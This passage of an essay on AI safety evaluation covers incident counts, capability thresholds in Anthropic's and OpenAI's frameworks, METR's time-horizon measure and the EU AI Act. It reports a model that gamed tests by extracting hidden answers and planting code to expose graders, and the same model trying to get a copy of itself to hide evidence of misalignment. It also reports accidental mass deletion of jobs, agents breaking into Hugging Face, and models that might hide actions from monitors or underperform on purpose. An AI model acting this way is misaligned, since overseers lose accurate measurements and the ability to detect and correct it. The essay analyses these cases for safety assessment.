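The count rises by 60% even though the true number has fallen by 20%. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. When Mythos Preview was released, Anthropic's main monitoring system covered most of its staff's work with AI agents, but only a small sample of some other internal traffic and little of the activity in training and evaluations. In two incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The system's first stage flagged both, but a later stage, which concentrates on the most dangerous pathways, didn't pass them on to researchers. If that stage had covered more kinds of incident, the count would have been higher for the same behaviour.

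A simple count also gives a leaked document the same weight as a break-in at another company. The American nuclear regulator avoids this problem by calculating how close each near miss came to core damage. To do the same, AI developers would need a model of how an unauthorised action could lead to a catastrophe, including the chance that each remaining safeguard fails.

The biggest gap in the incident count may be actions that a model successfully hides. A model that hides its actions well may be more dangerous than one that blunders openly. A fall in the count is therefore good news only if separate evidence shows that monitors would still have noticed any incidents.

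### Safety and the setting in which a model works

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already argued, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that tests of a model alone cannot establish whether it is safe. They write mainly about misuse. For example, a phishing email may say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. To reliably refuse all such requests, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. They argue that an attacker can nearly always hide the context in this way, so a model will either help with some attacks or refuse a lot of harmless work.

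They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in filters that block fraudulent emails. They think testers should still test models, but mainly to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would prefer outsiders to lead this testing, because a developer that proved that its own model was useful for hacking would have to admit that it was releasing a dangerous product.

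Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but they have different safeguards and users, so the risk from each is different. A capability test of the shared model can't measure that difference.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of these points but objects to the general rule. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that developers have to decide case by case.

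Missing context is also a weaker objection when the danger is that the model itself acts badly. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. In many of the Mythos Preview incidents, the model had enough information to recognise that its action was wrong. Its instructions contained explicit warnings, or Anthropic found internal activity associated with rule-breaking and concealment while the model was acting. How often a model takes such actions anyway depends partly on the model, and behaviour tests can measure this if they are realistic enough.

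Such a test provides one factor in the calculation. Suppose two companies use the same model, which takes two bad actions per million tasks. One has it draft a million letters a year, and an employee reads each one before it goes out. The other has it make a million changes a year to a hospital's computer systems, and nobody checks them. Both companies can expect about two bad actions a year, but only those at the hospital are likely to put people in danger.

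## Safety frameworks and EU rules: decisions made on test results

The largest AI developers have written safety frameworks for themselves that link test results to duties. The frameworks set out in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without stronger protection. A misleading score can therefore leave a dangerous model without protection, or make a company pay for protection it doesn't need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

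### From a threat to a duty

Under most frameworks, the developer describes a threat, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would seriously add to that threat. The developer then runs tests meant to show that the model is below the threshold. If it can't show this, it has to add protections.

OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework in this way to GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it reported preliminary evidence, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. After more tests, it concluded that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The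 designation required stronger safeguards but not an estimate of how many attacks would follow or what they would cost.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company asks at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During training, for example, it cuts frontier models off from the live internet because it can't yet rely on them to behave well. The same test result can therefore lead to different duties at different stages.

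Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
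| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research | Replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and check critical AI development, and test alignment |

Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" at each threshold that the harm remains unlikely or hasn't become significantly more likely. It doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't.

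### Why ability is the trigger

Koessler and colleagues compare three possible triggers for protective measures. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure early on but only loosely related to harm. The model's abilities are more closely related to harm, but measuring them takes testing. Risk estimates would be the ideal trigger, but for AI they are still too unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which abilities would push risk above that level, and base most decisions on tests for those abilities.

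In an invented example, a regulator decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack. About 1,000 people a year attempt one, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success without AI.

1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000 a year without AI

The regulator would then allow AI to double each attacker's chance of success, so the capability threshold is the amount of help that doubles it. Testers can look for that amount of help without counting attackers again. But if 10,000 people would attempt an attack, the same threshold allows ten times as much added risk as the regulator intended, even if the model's test results haven't changed.

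In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. Giving likelihood so little weight can make a threshold too strict, for instance if few attackers could get access to the model. It can also lead a company to unintentionally allow far more risk under its cyber threshold than under its biological one.

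A limit on risk would also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But the company would have a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so little data it could do so without obviously cheating. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors each estimate one step of an attack. Critics of risk limits object that society would have to agree on how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits. That is a weak reason to prefer capability thresholds, because a company that sets one is also deciding how much danger to accept, without saying so.

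### What a low score can show

Barnett and Thiergart say that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a cyber benchmark. When another team gave it better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

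To infer safety from a low score, a developer needs further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three for models that already exist, and judge whether developers could justify them:

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For AI acting by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps, if they can find every route that attackers could | Much harder, because the AI may notice routes that people don't |
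| A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task | Perhaps, if they understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how, because the AI may not need the tested skill |
| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps, if they have better access than attackers | Unclear how, because the AI may do badly on purpose |

The assumption about test tasks is hard to meet. A low score is reassuring only if anyone who could do the dangerous task could also pass the test. The virology exam described earlier doesn't meet that condition for laboratory work, because practising virologists got most of its questions wrong. A model could fail such an exam and still help someone in a laboratory.

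Developers also use today's tests to decide whether to continue training more powerful models. This assumes that warning signs appear long enough before a dangerous ability for the next round of tests to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify this assumption. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale made a model dangerous. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. It also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

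The developers' best reply is that testers only need to get more out of a model than attackers will, even if they don't find the limit of its ability. Anthropic's 2024 rules required testers to match the effort the company expected from attackers. Testers often have advantages too, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in principle for misuse, though they think current tests fall well short of that standard. The reply fails if attackers steal the model or the developer publishes its weights, since attackers can then do whatever the testers did. It also doesn't cover a model that acts by itself and uses abilities no tester found.

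A developer can also add protections before it is sure they are necessary, as Anthropic has done when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. This limits the harm if tests miss an ability. The approach works well as long as the protections are practical, but it is much less useful when the only adequate protection would be to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They consider so many of these assumptions unjustifiable at present that the rule would probably stop most frontier development. The lower-bound argument doesn't establish that such a strict rule is right, because failing to find an ability is still evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often testers would find the ability if the model had it, as with Anthropic's audits for misalignment. The developer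 therefore needs separate evidence of how often they would find it.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. If the model didn't cheat, the score shows that it can do the test task, but the virology trial found a wide gap between answering questions and helping a novice in a laboratory.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can handle. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths and finding where the chance of success crosses 50%.

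METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend, and METR used it as part of its case that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

In June 2026 METR (2026) couldn't produce a comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. In others it planted code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark them. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

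| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, which is nearly two years of progress if time horizons double every five months. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The last is far outside the range its tasks can measure, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

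METR still had to judge the risk, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. This is reasonable evidence, but a trend is least helpful for recognising a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to approve the text before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

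Suppose the next model scores 20 hours under METR's usual rule. It may be more able than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it may be equally able but lose fewer tasks to cheating. The difference may also be noise, because 20 hours is well within the earlier interval. A more able model could even score lower if it cheats on tasks that it could have solved properly.

Cheating is evidence about risk. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, because more dangerous tendencies would then probably have come to light too. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. This is more plausible because, in one incident OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

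### A doubled pace of progress

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The threshold doesn't depend on any one set of tasks.

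Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is

3 × 3 = 9 times a year

A doubled rate would mean a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase in a year. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling the researchers' output isn't enough, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

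Anthropic watches the pace because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Its tests had also become less useful for deciding whether a model had reached its previous threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that ruling out that ability required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

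The pace of progress is a more direct measure of what Anthropic fears than a score on research tasks. But a doubling can only be observed after it has happened, so an early warning depends on the company's own forecast. Measuring the pace also requires a measure of overall ability, which usually comes from benchmarks, and these run out of hard tasks. Anthropic then has to separate the effect of automation from the effects of more staff and more chips.

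In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold isn't met if AI assistance only offsets a slowdown. For example, a shortage of chips might halve the pace of progress, and AI assistance might double it again. The overall pace would be unchanged, although half of the progress would now depend on AI. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means that a steady pace is no evidence that AI's role in research or its opportunities for sabotage have stayed the same. This was the third wording of the threshold since February, and Anthropic writes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

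### From fixed thresholds to risk reports

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic removed the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

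Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons, one of which is that nobody could tell whether some models close to a threshold had passed it. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

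Anthropic's other reasons concern competition and politics. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that governments had moved slowly and that some of the security measures it would eventually need are beyond any single company. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause.

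Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe each threat, the test results, the protections and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. This can be more informative than a threshold because test results are used as evidence alongside information about access, use and monitoring. For example, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview rated the model as higher risk even though its behaviour scores had improved.

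The disadvantage is that almost no result now obliges Anthropic to stop. It promises to delay development in two situations. The first is if it has a clear lead with a model above the research threshold and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In any other situation, pausing is optional.

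If risk across the industry is high, Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a report that relies heavily on this argument. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that if every company judges its added risk against what it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

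In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also concerned at first, and still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but defends deployment anyway, that won't alarm the public as a pause would. Anthropic also still judges most of its own work. It must get an outside review only if a model passes the research threshold and the published report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

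On balance, though, they prefer the new policy. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. They think it's better to admit this than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

The uncertainty of the tests doesn't by itself justify dropping the commitment. Anthropic could have treated every unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as it did when it introduced stronger biological safeguards. That policy is hard to sustain because it could require Anthropic to pause while its competitors continue, so the case for the change depends mostly on the argument about competition.

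OpenAI has since proposed a new numerical trigger. In late 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the n correct pieces the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

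perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower values are better. Perplexity doesn't run out of hard tasks as quickly as a benchmark does. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show which abilities have improved, so as a proxy for risk it has much the same weakness as training compute.

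### What the EU asks for beyond test scores

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a first filter. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As Koessler and colleagues note, the Act also requires measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and a capability score alone can't establish either.

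The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. For each systemic risk, the chapter on safety and security requires signatories to:

1. describe scenarios in which the model leads to serious harm
2. gather evidence from outside the model, such as incident data and forecasts, as well as test results
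3. model how the harm would come about
4. estimate its probability and severity
5. decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as abilities the testers failed to bring out

Developers must therefore do more than report benchmark scores. The safety margin also partly addresses Barnett and Thiergart's concern, since it requires developers to allow for a model being able to do more than it did in the tests.

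But the code doesn't require a numerical risk estimate. A signatory may give a probability and an amount of damage, as quantitative models of cyberattacks do, or call the harm "unlikely" and its impact "high". Under the code, developers also define their levels of acceptable risk mainly by what a model can do, so capability thresholds remain central. Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly what the code expects.

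Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can easily see whether a developer has left out an estimate, but it will find it harder to show that an estimate is wrong, especially if the estimate is a verbal rating like Anthropic's. The American nuclear regulator could correct its calculation for Davis-Besse because it had written down the numbers it used.
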